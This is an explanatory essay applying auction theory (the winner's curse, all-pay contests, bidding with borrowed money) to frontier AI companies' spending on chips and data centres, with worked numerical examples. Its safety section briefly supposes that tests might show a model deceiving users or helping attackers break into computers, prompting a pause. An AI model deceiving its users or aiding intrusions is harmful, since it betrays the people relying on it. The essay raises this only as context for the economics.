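# The winner's curse and the race to invest in frontier AI computing

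## What the winner's curse is and why it is raised about AI spending

The winner's curse is the tendency of auction winners to overpay for things of uncertain value because they have overestimated them. Suppose students bid on a jar of coins without knowing the total, and the highest bidder receives the value of the coins in notes. Even if the students' guesses are right on average, the highest bidder will usually be someone who guessed too high. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, ran this sale with 419 business students in Boston, using jars of coins or paper clips that were each worth $8. Although the students' average guess was only $5.13, the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost about two dollars.

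The coins are worth the same to everyone in the room, and no one can count them first. Economists say an item has a common value when it is worth about the same to every bidder but none of them knows how much when bidding. A private value differs between bidders, and each bidder knows their own. Someone who wants a painting for the living room and will never resell it has a private value for it. Other people's opinions of the painting give that buyer no reason to reconsider, and winning is no sign of having overpaid. Most business purchases mix the two. The value of the right to drill under a patch of seabed depends on how much oil is there, which is the same for every company, but a company with a platform next door can extract it more cheaply.

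*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes a harsh form of the curse, in which the winner pays more than the thing is worth and loses money, from a mild form, in which the winner may still make a profit, but less than it expected. Thaler adds that the curse cannot occur if all the bidders are rational. A rational bidder would consider beforehand what it would mean to have the highest estimate, and would bid lower to allow for it. So the curse is a mistake that a company could in principle learn to avoid.

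The idea comes from the oil business. In the early 1960s, the American company Atlantic Refining won nearly everything it bid for at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and the spending strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked in its research department, later told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that management then asked the researchers for a better way to bid. Meanwhile, everyone else in the company privately corrected for the same problem. The geologists lowered their odds of finding oil, the geophysicists shrank the targets, and Bill Campbell in research had already taken off about 30 percent. At the next sale, Capen recalled, "our bids were so low we didn't buy anything."

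Campbell, Capen and their colleague Bob Clapp then built a proper model of the bidding, and in 1971, when the company had become Atlantic Richfield, they published the paper that gave the winner's curse its name. They noted that since 1950 the oil industry had earned less in the Gulf than a local credit union would have paid. They explained that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, so its estimates can be right on average across all its bids and still be too high for the tracts it wins. A mathematical model in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported this explanation under more general conditions. The number of rivals also matters. In a passage that Thaler quotes, the three engineers remark that a company might feel fine about beating two or three others, but ought to feel ill about beating fifty.

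The best-known test of the idea outside oil came in 2000, when several European governments auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phone service. A licence gave its holder the right to use certain radio frequencies, in Britain until the end of 2021, to carry fast data to phones. Britain sold first, with thirteen companies qualified to bid for five licences. After 150 rounds the government had raised £22.5 billion, against press forecasts of £2 billion to £5 billion. Binmore and Klemperer, who led the economists advising on the design, concede in *The Biggest Auction Ever* (2002) that nobody knew at the time how 3G would work or what products it would lead to. Peter Bonfield, the chief executive of BT, one of the winners, later said the industry had spent £10 billion too much, according to Geoffrey Myers, who wrote a 2023 book on spectrum auctions. People still cite the case because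 the bidders were large companies with plenty of time to prepare, and if they could overpay, anyone could. One had hired two Nobel prizewinners to look for arguments against an early version of the rules. Binmore and Klemperer did not accept that the companies had overpaid, and compared the purchase to other big industrial gambles, such as developing a new aircraft.

### What AI companies are buying

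The companies that build AI are now placing much larger bets on another technology with an uncertain payoff. They are buying compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Most of this spending is capital expenditure, or capex, which goes to long-lived assets. NVIDIA is the main seller of the chips, though Amazon and Google also design their own. In November 2026, NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for a single quarter. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capex of the first four at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, either belong to a hyperscaler, as Google's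 does, or rent compute from one, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A lab that rents often signs a compute commitment, a contract to pay for future capacity whether or not it needs it.

Companies have to order all this early. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in remarks reported by Fortune (2026) in February that building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told shareholders in 2026 that its cloud business pays for land, power, buildings and chips six to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia orders slow-to-make components ahead of its own sales, according to its November 2025 results as reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

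So the buyers must guess. At the end of 2025 Amodei did not know whether Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion, but the company already had to decide how much compute to have in 2027. Buying too little would lose customers and buying too much could mean bankruptcy, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. The assets also last for different lengths of time. Alphabet, in figures quoted by Fitzgerald, expects to use a server for six years and a data centre for between seven and 40. A data centre built too early may fill later, but chips bought too early mostly just get old.

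Total demand for AI in 2028 is close to a common value. No one knows it now, and the company with the highest forecast will tend to place the largest order for compute. The companies that own the most compute may therefore be the ones that overestimated demand. The comparison with the jar of coins is loose in important ways, though, because nobody is auctioning the AI market. Several companies can win at once, and one that buys too much compute can rent the surplus to a rival. Part of the value is also private, since Amazon knows its own customers better than anyone else does.

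### Misjudging, racing and borrowing

People who worry about AI spending often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that the buyers misjudge what compute will be worth, that they spend too much because their rivals do, and that they borrow too much.

The winner's curse is a special case of misjudgement in which competition causes the loss, because the purchase goes to whoever overestimated its value the most. A company with no rivals and no debts can also misjudge demand and build a data centre for customers who never come.

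A race can shrink companies' profits even when their forecasts are correct. Suppose two companies both know that a market will bring in $100 billion before building costs, and that whichever builds more will take most of it. If each spends $45 billion, they split the market and clear $5 billion each. They would have cleared $40 billion each if both had spent only $10 billion, but neither could trust the other to stop there. Customers may benefit from the extra capacity. Myers suggests that something similar happened in Britain's 3G auction in 2000. The four existing mobile operators feared they would be finished without a licence, so they may have been willing to bid up to the value of their whole mobile business, which was more than the licence alone was worth. Binmore and Klemperer reply that newcomers, who had no such business to lose, drove the prices up.

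The more a company borrows, the smaller the forecasting error it can survive. A compute commitment has the same effect as a loan, because the payments are due whatever happens to sales. Amodei illustrated this with Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, the company could in theory commit to about $1 trillion of compute a year. But if revenue then came in at $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Revenue would have been a fifth below the forecast, which is a small error by this industry's standards. A company that had paid the same sum out of spare cash would have disappointed its shareholders but survived.

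### Three readings of the build-out

People who agree on the spending figures interpret them in three main ways. Some think the heaviest spenders are the most optimistic forecasters, who will find when their data centres open that customers want less, or will pay less, than they assumed. Others think the companies see the risk of overbuilding but continue because each fears falling behind more than wasting money. Still others think demand is growing so fast that the companies are building roughly what customers will pay for, and that a few lean years are normal when companies build ahead of demand.

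Amodei's public warnings are closer to the view that optimists are overpaying, at least at some companies. In December 2025, he suggested that some firms were taking on too much risk with commitments in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). He runs a competitor of those firms, so his warning is not neutral, though it also conflicts somewhat with his own interest in looking confident to investors.

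*The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) uses a small table of companies' choices to show how a costly race can arise. If everyone invests aggressively, they reach parity at great expense. If everyone holds back, spending stays in line with proven demand, but this requires trust. A company that holds back alone risks losing capacity, staff and customers. Buntz adds that careers matter too, since an executive who overspends along with everyone else can blame the consensus, while one who held back and missed the boom cannot.

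Jassy argues that the investment is sound. He told Amazon's shareholders that its cloud business sells capacity as fast as it installs it, and that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity it was paying for in 2026. His main named example was OpenAI, which had committed to more than $100 billion. This should reassure Amazon's shareholders more than anyone else, because the contract moves much of the forecasting risk from Amazon to OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue was then reportedly running at nearly $30 billion a year, and the risk returns to Amazon if OpenAI cannot pay.

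The headline numbers are consistent with all three readings. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found both strong AI demand and enormous spending in the October 2026 results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders, meaning the cash they earn from operations minus their capex, fell by 70 percent in a year. That drop would appear at this stage whether the companies are too optimistic and heading for losses, racing reluctantly, or building sensibly.

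### Why this bears on safety

Some of these companies must also decide whether a new AI model is safe enough to train further or release. If tests show that a model deceives its users or helps attackers break into computers, the careful choice may be to pause for some months and fix it. A pause delays revenue and leaves expensive machines idle or doing less profitable work. Does past spending make a company less willing to pause?

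In standard economic theory, having overpaid should not change a company's later decisions. The money is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can recover it, and only future costs and benefits should count. Binmore and Klemperer explain this with a thought experiment about phone licences. If the government had refunded the licence fees with interest in 2010, the phone companies would have gone on charging whatever price earned them the most, and the only change would have been that their shareholders were richer. Likewise, if a frontier lab were refunded everything it paid for its chips, it would still have the chips, its next model would be just as dangerous, and releasing that model would bring in the same revenue.

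The same paper contains a small piece of contrary evidence. Two of the British winners said the high price had encouraged them to develop 3G services faster than if the spectrum had been free. This evidence is weak, because a company that has just spent billions has reasons to sound eager, but it is what one would expect if managers feel they must justify a purchase by using it quickly.

A company may also have good reasons to hurry that involve no mistake about sunk costs. Once it owns the chips, another training run costs little more than the electricity and the staff. If it has signed compute commitments or taken out loans, it must keep making payments during a pause. Hyperscalers with large profits elsewhere could cover those payments for a while, but a lab that had committed as heavily as in Amodei's example might not survive.

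## Bidding for something whose value nobody knows

Economists' standard model of an auction for something with a common value lets us calculate how far off the winner's estimate tends to be. In the version used in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001), the item, say a licence, has a true value V that is the same for every bidder. Each of n bidders has a private estimate equal to V plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and +e. The bidders know e, but not V or one another's estimates. Each submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the licence and pays what it bid, which makes this a first-price auction.

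Each bidder's estimate is right on average, but the highest estimate is too high on average. The n estimates are scattered along a line from V − e to V + e, and they cut it into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, 2e/(n + 1). The highest estimate is one gap below the top of the line, so on average it exceeds V by e − 2e/(n + 1), or e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

Suppose the licence is worth 100 and each bidder's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 70 to 130. The highest estimate averages 110 with two bidders, 120 with five and about 124.5 with ten. If everyone bids their own estimate, the winner overpays by an average of 10, 20 or about 24.5, even though no bidder is biased or badly informed.

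### How much to take off

With five bidders, a company that takes 20 off its estimate will only break even on average, so to make a profit it should take off a bit more. The economist Robert Wilson solved this problem in 1977 by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of bidding rules that no bidder would want to abandon as long as the others kept to theirs. In Kagel and Levin's version, each company bids about e below its estimate, so a company with an estimate of 125 bids about 95. With five bidders, the winner's estimate averages 120, so it pays 90 on average for something worth 100. With n bidders, the winner's expected profit is 2e/(n + 1).

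The approximation matters only near the bottom of the range of possible values. If there are five bidders and everyone knows that no licence is worth less than 50, a company with an estimate of 80 should bid 60 rather than 50. At an estimate of 110, the extra amount falls from 10 to less than 1.

Bidding higher than the rule wins more sales but lowers average profit. Suppose four companies follow the rule and the fifth takes only 20 off its estimate. The fifth company wins 37 percent of sales instead of 20 percent, but it earns only about 3 on each one, so its average profit per sale entered falls from 2 to about 1.2. If it takes off 40 instead, it earns about 18 when it wins, but it wins only one sale in twelve, so it averages about 1.5.

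The 30 that a bidder takes off has two parts, which move in opposite directions as rivals arrive:

| Bidders | Highest estimate, on average | Taken off to break even | Taken off for profit | Price paid, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| 10 | 124.5 | 24.5 | 5.5 | 94.5 |

A company that outbids nine informed rivals learns that all nine thought the licence was worth less, which is much stronger evidence that its own estimate is too high than outbidding one rival would be. So the break-even part grows with the number of bidders. More competition also reduces the profit part, and in this model the two changes cancel out.

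Having more rivals is a reason to bid higher when each bidder knows what the item is worth to it, but a manager who bids higher against nine rivals when nobody knows the value is making an expensive mistake. The need for caution is easier to see in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid. Bidders there have no reason to bid low to protect their profit, because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price. Even so, the right bid is 18 below the estimate with five bidders and 24 below with ten.

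Kagel and Levin warn that economists use "winner's curse" in two senses. Many theorists mean the size of the correction, 20 in the five-bidder case, even when every bidder makes it in full and earns a profit. More commonly, the term means the failure to make the correction, which is the sense that matters for whether companies overpay.

As the number of bidders grows, the profit of 2e/(n + 1) shrinks towards zero and the price approaches the true value, although no single bidder knows that value. Klemperer (2004), in *Auctions*, credits Wilson and Paul Milgrom with finding the general conditions under which this happens. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, report a related result, that having information nobody else has matters more for a bidder's profit than having accurate information. If two companies hold the same excellent estimate, they bid against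 each other until neither profits, while a third with a cruder estimate that only it holds may still make money.

### Watching the others drop out

In an ascending auction, the price climbs until only one bidder remains, and everyone can see when the others drop out. Britain's 3G sale worked roughly this way. Suppose five companies estimate the value of the licence, which is really worth 100, at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The company with the lowest estimate should drop out at 80. It could win at that price only if all the others quit at the same moment, which would mean they had all estimated 80 too.

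When it drops out, the others learn what the lowest estimate was. Because the errors spread evenly on both sides of V, the best guess at the true value is the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates. Each remaining company should therefore stay in until the price reaches the midpoint between 80 and its own estimate. The company that guessed 110 drops out at 95, and the one that guessed 120 wins at that price. The winner had overestimated the licence by 20, but after seeing the first rival leave, it could work out that the licence was worth about 100.

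Careful bidders pay more in this kind of auction. Milgrom and Weber explain that the extra information weakens the winner's curse, so bidders can bid more aggressively. On average, the five-bidder licence sells for 90 in a first-price auction, 92 in a second-price auction and 95 in an ascending one. For the same reason, a seller can raise the expected price by publishing honest expert appraisals.

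With careless bidders the effect is the opposite. If the likely winner has not allowed for its overestimate, new information will on average make it less optimistic, and the price will fall. Experimenters have used this difference to tell careful bidders from careless ones.

Buyers of AI computing get a weaker version of this information. They can see one another's spending plans, but nobody drops out at a visible price. A company that raises its capital spending may have seen strong demand, or it may just be keeping up with its rivals.

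### When one bidder has an advantage

The winner's curse is worse for the other bidders when everyone knows that one company can make slightly more from the licence than they can. Klemperer (2002) explains why in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*. The stronger company will drop out only if its own information suggests a low value, so a weaker company that beats it has probably overestimated by even more than a winner usually does. The weaker companies therefore bid cautiously. Outbidding cautious rivals is no sign of having overestimated, so the stronger company can bid with less fear of the curse, which gives the weaker ones still more reason for caution. The stronger company usually wins, and at a low price.

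His example is the mobile licence for Los Angeles, which the US government sold in 1995. Pacific Telephone ran the local fixed-line network and had a well-known name and a database of potential customers. Before the sale, it warned in the Wall Street Journal that any rival that outbid it in California would never make a profit. It also hired a prominent auction theorist to give seminars on the winner's curse to the rest of the industry. The Los Angeles licence sold for $26 per resident. The Chicago licence, which the main local phone company was not allowed to bid for, sold for $31, although Chicago had lower incomes and slower expected growth.

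Pacific Telephone's warning was good economics, and it also served the company's interests. Kagel and Levin raise a similar suspicion that oil companies might talk about the winner's curse to get rivals to bid less.

With two bidders, almost any advantage is enough to decide the auction. Levin and Kagel (2003), in *Almost Common Values Auctions Revisited*, start from a game in which two people bid for the combined contents of their wallets, each knowing only what is in their own. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. If both value the prize equally, each should bid twice what is in their own wallet. If one values it even slightly more, the other can expect to win only when the favoured bidder's wallet is empty, and so should bid no more than their own wallet holds. The favoured bidder then wins every time. If each wallet is equally likely to hold any amount up to $100, the average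 price falls from about $67 to $50.

Levin and Kagel show that the effect mostly disappears once there is a second ordinary bidder. The favoured bidder then wins only slightly more than a third of the time, because an ordinary bidder who wins may just have beaten another ordinary bidder. They also cite a game studied by other economists in which a favoured bidder raises the price because its rivals have no reason to back off. The small number of bidders may explain much of the Los Angeles result, since two large phone companies had made deals that barred them from bidding and a third stayed away. A start-up competing for data-centre capacity faces Amazon and other giants, but if it outbids them it should still ask why each was unwilling to pay more.

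### Bidders who half understand

Most real bidders probably fall somewhere between the careful bidder and the careless one. Eyster and Rabin (2005) model such bidders in *Cursed Equilibrium*. Their bidders correctly predict how often rivals will bid high or low, but underestimate how much those bids depend on what the rivals know. A number called chi measures this mistake, from 0 for a fully rational bidder to 1 for a bidder who treats rivals' bids as if they had nothing to do with the item's value.

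Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car on sale for $1,000. There is a 50% chance that it is a dud, worth nothing to anyone. Otherwise it is worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The seller knows which it is and will sell it for $1,000 only if it is a dud, so a rational buyer refuses. A buyer with a chi of 1 ignores what the seller's willingness to sell implies about the car and values it at $1,500. A buyer with a chi between 0 and 1 values it at $1,500 times chi, so buys the dud whenever chi is above two-thirds.

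Under a symmetry assumption, they also prove that this mistake can cause losses on average only if there are at least four bidders. A second-price auction for the licence shows why. Fully cursed bidders bid their estimates, so the price is the second-highest estimate. With three bidders, that is the middle estimate, which is right on average because estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. With four, the winner pays 106 on average for the licence, which is worth 100, and with ten it pays about 119.

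These bidders are odd, though, because they have seen enough bidding to know exactly how their rivals behave, yet they have not noticed their own losses. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) drops the assumption that bidders predict their rivals correctly, but keeps their mistake about what the rivals' behaviour reveals. This version suits purchases that a company makes only once, such as a takeover, because the company has no earlier purchase to learn from.

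The same error can occur without an auction. An example from Cohen and Li can be read as a company deciding whether to enter a new market. The market is good with probability three-quarters, and an informed rival enters exactly when it is good. A company that enters alongside the rival earns 1. A company that enters alone loses 1 if the market is good and 5 if it is bad. A rational company sees that it would be alone only in a bad market, so it values entry at ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 5, or −½. A cursed company expects to be alone a quarter of the time, but does not connect this with the market being bad. It expects to lose 2 on average if it is alone, so it values entry at ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2, or +¼, and enters.

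### Bidding with other people's money

A company can also bid too much without making a mistake. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be worth 200 or nothing, and nobody can find out which before the sale. Everyone agrees it is worth 100 on average, so nobody can win by overestimating it. A company that has to pay its bid in full whatever happens should bid no more than 100.

In *High Bids and Broke Winners*, Zheng (2001) worked out how bidders behave when they can go bankrupt. For example, a company with 20 of its own money might bid 180 by borrowing 160 without interest. If the prize is worth 200, the company repays the loan and comes out 20 ahead. If the prize is worthless, it goes bankrupt and loses its 20. When both outcomes are equally likely, 180 is the most the company can bid without expecting a loss, but its lender expects to lose 80.

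A richer company has more to lose. If it has 50 of its own money, it should stop bidding at 150, and the poorer company will outbid it. In Zheng's model, when credit is this cheap, the bidder with the least money wins the auction and is the most likely to go bankrupt. Klemperer writes that when defaulting costs little, companies are "bidding for options on prizes rather than the prizes themselves".

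The problem goes away if lenders charge for the risk. A lender that is repaid only half the time must charge 100 percent interest to break even. At that rate, no company should bid more than 100, whether rich or poor. At 10 percent interest, the company with 20 of its own can still bid up to about 165. Above 100 percent, the richest bidder wins because poorer companies have to borrow more at the high rate.

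Zheng wrote the paper with the C block auction in mind. In this 1996 sale of mobile-phone frequencies, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let the winners pay over ten years, at an interest rate tied to the government's own borrowing. Winning bids, mostly from start-ups, came to $10.2 billion, almost three times as much per potential customer as buyers had paid for earlier blocks. Many of the winners then went bankrupt, including NextWave, which had bid $4.74 billion. By the time Zheng wrote, the FCC had collected almost none of the money, and a resale of some of the licences in 1999 had brought in only about $400 million. These events fit the model well, but the bids would have looked the same if the start-ups had simply believed their own forecasts.

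Zheng shows that a seller can sometimes gain by lending to the winner at less than the market rate, because cheap loans let poorer companies push up the price that a richer one pays. If the loans are too cheap, a poor company wins instead and the seller bears the loss. Zheng (2009), in *The Default-Prone U.S. Toxic Asset Auction Plan*, criticized the US Treasury's plan to lend to buyers of banks' bad assets on similar grounds. In that model, moderately poor bidders beat the rich ones and default whenever the assets prove worthless.

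The rules of the auction matter too. *Bidding into the Red* (Board, 2007) finds that when bidders can go bankrupt, second-price auctions lead to higher prices and more bankruptcies than first-price auctions. In simple numerical examples, the second-price rule raises prices by 20 percent and the chance of bankruptcy by 5 percent. A second-price bidder does not know what it will have to pay, and that uncertainty is less of a threat to a company that can limit its losses through bankruptcy.

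Whether the seller should mind depends on what is left after a bankruptcy. When the British government took over the rail company Connex's franchise in south-east England, most of the staff and assets stayed in place and the service carried on much as before. When the broadcaster ITV Digital collapsed after bidding aggressively for football rights, it owed £178 million and was losing 7 percent of its customers a month. In Board's model, sellers prefer the auction rule with the higher bids if they expect to recover most of the value, and the one with fewer bankruptcies if they expect to recover little.

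A frontier lab that signs a compute commitment far beyond its means is like Zheng's poor bidder, and the company that builds the data centres for it is like the lender. If the lab failed, the supplier would at least still own the data centres and could rent them to someone else.

The comparison also leaves out much of what a real company loses by going bankrupt. Zheng's bidders lose only the money they brought to one sale. Kagel and Levin point out that a bidder who expects to profit from later auctions has a reason to stay solvent, which may cancel out the temptation to gamble. A lab with good prospects has a lot to lose by going bankrupt, so the temptation should be strongest for a lab already in trouble.

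### Good bids that lose money

Rational bidders earn a profit on average, 10 in the first-price example with five bidders, so a company that keeps losing money has either made the same mistake repeatedly or been very unlucky. But the result of a single auction is weak evidence of whether a bid was good. A fully liable company that makes a good bid of 90 for the prize worth 200 or nothing will still lose all 90 half the time, and one that overpays at 130 will make a profit of 70 just as often.

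Over many separate sales, luck evens out, so a bidder's average result reflects how well they bid. But the values of five phone licences in one country, or of several companies' data centres built for the same wave of AI demand, depend largely on one unknown, how much customers will pay. If customers pay less than expected, all the buyers may lose money at once, however carefully each of them bid.

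Bankruptcy is ambiguous for a different reason. A winner that goes broke may have misjudged the value, or it may have bid sensibly with mostly borrowed money. Telling which requires knowing what it expected when it bid and how much of its own money was at risk.

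## Contests in which the losers pay too

A company that loses a race to build data centres has already spent its money, unlike a losing bidder in an ordinary auction. Rivals in such a race can together spend far too much, even if each knows exactly what the prize is worth.

The classic example is the auction in Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay and gets nothing. A blog post, Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), describes a game in which player A has bid 95 cents and player B has bid $1. A loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. So A bids again, B faces the same choice, and the price climbs past a dollar. Shubik advised playing the game with a large crowd at a party, when people are in high spirits and slow to calculate.

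Rational bidders can escalate too. Ødegaard and Zheng's *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (2022) shows that when only two bidders are left and bids rise in five-cent steps, the one who is behind should raise nine times out of ten and otherwise quit. Raising adds ten cents to what that bidder will owe, but it also gives them the lead, which is worth ten cents because the rival has a one in ten chance of quitting and leaving them the dollar. With these odds, once both have bid, they pay more than a dollar between them in almost four games out of ten. An earlier draft, *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (2017), shows that the seller still collects no more than a dollar on average, contrary to Shubik's conjecture, because rational bidders allow for the escalation before they first bid.

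Both bidders avoid the sunk cost fallacy, since they rightly ignore what they have already bid and consider only what the next ten cents will buy. They still lose money because those ten cents buy a lead that the other can take back for the same price.

### Buying a chance of winning

Economists call a competition an all-pay contest when no entrant gets its spending back and only the winner gets the prize. In the strictest version, the all-pay auction, the biggest spender always wins. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth $100 million. If one settles on a budget of $60 million, the other can win by spending $61 million, so no fixed budget is safe. The solution is for each company to pick a budget at random between zero and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. A budget of $60 million then wins 60 percent of the time, so its average winnings equal the $60 million spent,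 and the same is true of any other budget.

Each company spends $50 million on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. Economists call the share of the prize's value that rivals spend competing for it rent dissipation, and here it averages 100 percent. In half of these contests, the two companies together spend more than $100 million. *Search Contests* (2026) credits the general result of full dissipation to Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, who proved it in 1996 for equal rivals who all know what the prize is worth. It also finds full dissipation in a setting closer to a research lab, where rivals pay for one random attempt after another until they have a result good enough to enter.

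In most real races, outspending a rival only improves the odds of winning. Gordon Tullock proposed a contest in 1980 in which spending works like buying raffle tickets, so a company that does a quarter of all the spending has a one-in-four chance of winning. If a company spends x and everyone together spends S, one more dollar raises its chance by (S − x)/S². The company should keep spending until that increase times the prize V equals one dollar. When n identical companies do this, each spends (n − 1)V/n².

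If four companies compete for a $1 trillion prize, each spends $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $250 billion, so its expected profit is $62.5 billion. Spending and expected profit are the same if the companies instead divide the market in proportion to their spending. In that case all four make $62.5 billion, whereas with a single winner, one company makes a profit of $812.5 billion and the other three lose $187.5 billion each.

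They would all be better off spending $100 billion each, because each would then expect to gain $150 billion. But if three of them spent that much, the fourth could raise its spending to about $248 billion and expect to gain about $205 billion, while each of the others would expect to gain only about $83 billion. More rivals also mean more waste. Two companies together spend half the value of the prize, four spend three-quarters, and ten spend nine-tenths.

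Companies in a race like this have little room for error. If the four companies have budgeted for a $1 trillion prize and it turns out to be worth less than $750 billion, they lose money as a group. A company without rivals could win the same prize for next to nothing, so it could make the same mistake and still profit.

Tullock's contest happens all at once, but real races last for years, and companies that fall behind may give up. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in contests with many rounds, such as a best-of-seven series, rivals often spend less in total than the prize is worth because those who fall behind get discouraged. When volatile conditions keep the laggards hopeful, total spending again comes close to the value of the prize. AI seems closer to the volatile case. *The Warring States Period*, a 2026 essay on the frontier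 labs, argues that the lead will stay contested unless one lab makes a decisive breakthrough in using AI to improve itself. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses Tullock's shares to study a race that can also end in disaster for every company.

### Fees that the market cannot support

The economist John Sutton studied why some industries have only a few large companies however big their markets grow. He attributed this to endogenous sunk costs, meaning money that companies choose to spend, mainly on advertising and research, because it wins customers. If entering an industry only requires building a standard factory, a market twice as large has room for more companies. If customers flock to the best product, companies respond to a larger market by spending more on the product, and the number that can survive hardly rises. Similarly, doubling the prize in Tullock's formula doubles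 what each company spends.

*Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Market for Mobile Telecommunications* (Gruber, 2002) applied this idea to phone licences. In Gruber's model, companies first commit to a licence fee and then compete for customers. Each extra competitor lowers what the others earn, so the higher the fee, the fewer companies the market can support. But a government that auctions five licences fixes the number of companies before anyone knows the fee. If the bidding goes above what five competing companies can earn back, some have to leave or the companies have to compete less hard.

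For example, a phone company with no competitors might earn 100 before paying for its licence, while two competing companies would earn about 44 each. If the licence fee is 40, both competitors make money. At 47, they lose money if they compete but make money if they collude and earn 50 each. At 60, they lose money even if they collude, so one has to leave the market. Gruber writes the range of fees that companies can recover only by colluding as Π(2) < L < Π(1)/2, where L is the fee, Π(2) is what each of two competitors earns and Π(1) is what a monopoly earns. Companies can also save money by building the network slowly, serving only the most profitable regions or sharing equipment with a rival.

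Binmore and Klemperer's argument that refunding the licence fees would not have changed phone prices holds only while the companies all survive and keep competing. If the fee bankrupts one of them, prices depend on who takes over its licence. Customers have fewer companies to choose from if a surviving rival buys it, but if a newcomer buys it cheaply, there is as much competition as before, and only the old shareholders and lenders lose.

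The fees do not fit the model well. It implies lower fees where there are more companies, but Britain, with five winners, and Germany, with six, raised more than €600 per inhabitant, while Denmark, with four, raised €96. Gruber suggests overbidding as one explanation, but comparing countries is a weak test of this because they sold their licences at different times during 2000 and 2001.

No government decides how many companies may build AI. If the companies spend more than the market can support, some will probably fail or merge, and the survivors could buy the failed companies' data centres cheaply.

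### Recent models of the AI race

In *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, Kuhle (2026) compares training an AI model to educating a person. Kuhle assumes that rewards rise exponentially with skill and that luck affects how much skill an investment produces. A few investors then earn enormous sums, which pull the average return far above the typical one. With one plausible set of numbers in Kuhle's formulas, a dollar invested returns $1.11 on average, but the typical investor gets back only 74 cents, and just over a third recover their money. If rewards rise slightly faster than in this example, investors put in as much as they can borrow.

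Failed investments alone do not amount to overinvestment, since a company that drills ten wells and finds oil in three may still do very well. Overinvestment follows from a second assumption, that part of the reward goes to those who outrank others. If half of it does, each investor values an extra point of skill at twice its value to the group, because half the investor's gain comes at rivals' expense.

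The application to AI is the weakest part of the paper. It is a short analogy, and the model's numbers are US household incomes and IQ scores. Kuhle cites Google's planned capital spending of $185 billion for 2026, after a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025, as a sign that companies are at their financial limits. But the gap is about $20 billion, and Google could surely borrow much more.

*The AI investment race* (2026) is a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In the paper's model, companies compete for a few dominant positions and commit money early to get a head start, partly by borrowing and by taking stakes in one another. Fitted to company accounts and disclosed deals, the model estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. The estimate is about three times where demand is less elastic, because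 customers there buy little more when prices fall, so extra capacity mostly takes sales from rivals.

The estimate depends heavily on demand, which nobody knows. The model also assumes that a few companies will take most of the market, and this assumption creates the race. Companies that invest 1.5 times the efficient amount don't necessarily lose money, because "efficient" refers to the benefit to society. Tullock's four companies, for example, waste most of the prize and still expect a profit.

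BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* used a contest model to estimate the industry's surplus (revenue minus capex and debt payments). The surplus shrinks as the companies commit more money. It can turn negative in a scenario where AI's productivity is half what they hoped and they lose some of their financing.

Competition can also hold spending down. *Power Couple* (2026), a paper on AI and renewable energy, models two developers that choose how capable to make their AI and then set their prices. In the model, competition can reduce what each gains from extra capability, and a dominant developer with large profits has more reason to expand. *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026), a Caixin Global commentary, argues that companies naturally invest too little in AI because so much of the benefit goes to others, and that the American stock-market bubble is correcting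 this.

### Which game the build-out resembles

A losing bid in the dollar auction buys nothing, but a company that loses the AI race can still use its compute to serve its own customers or rent it out. Being able to recover some of the money also encourages companies to spend more, which offsets the savings. If Tullock's four companies can each recover half their spending afterwards, every dollar they spend costs them only 50 cents, so they spend twice as much. Total spending on the $1 trillion prize rises to $1.5 trillion, but each company's unrecovered spending is still $187.5 billion and its expected gain is still $62.5 billion. Total capex can therefore exceed the value of the prize even if no company has miscalculated.

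The danger is that they may all need to rent out or sell their machines at once. If they expected to recover half but get back only a fifth, each has spent a net $300 billion for a share of the prize worth $250 billion. The BIS working paper describes busts of this kind, in which AI hardware has few other uses and forced sales push down its price.

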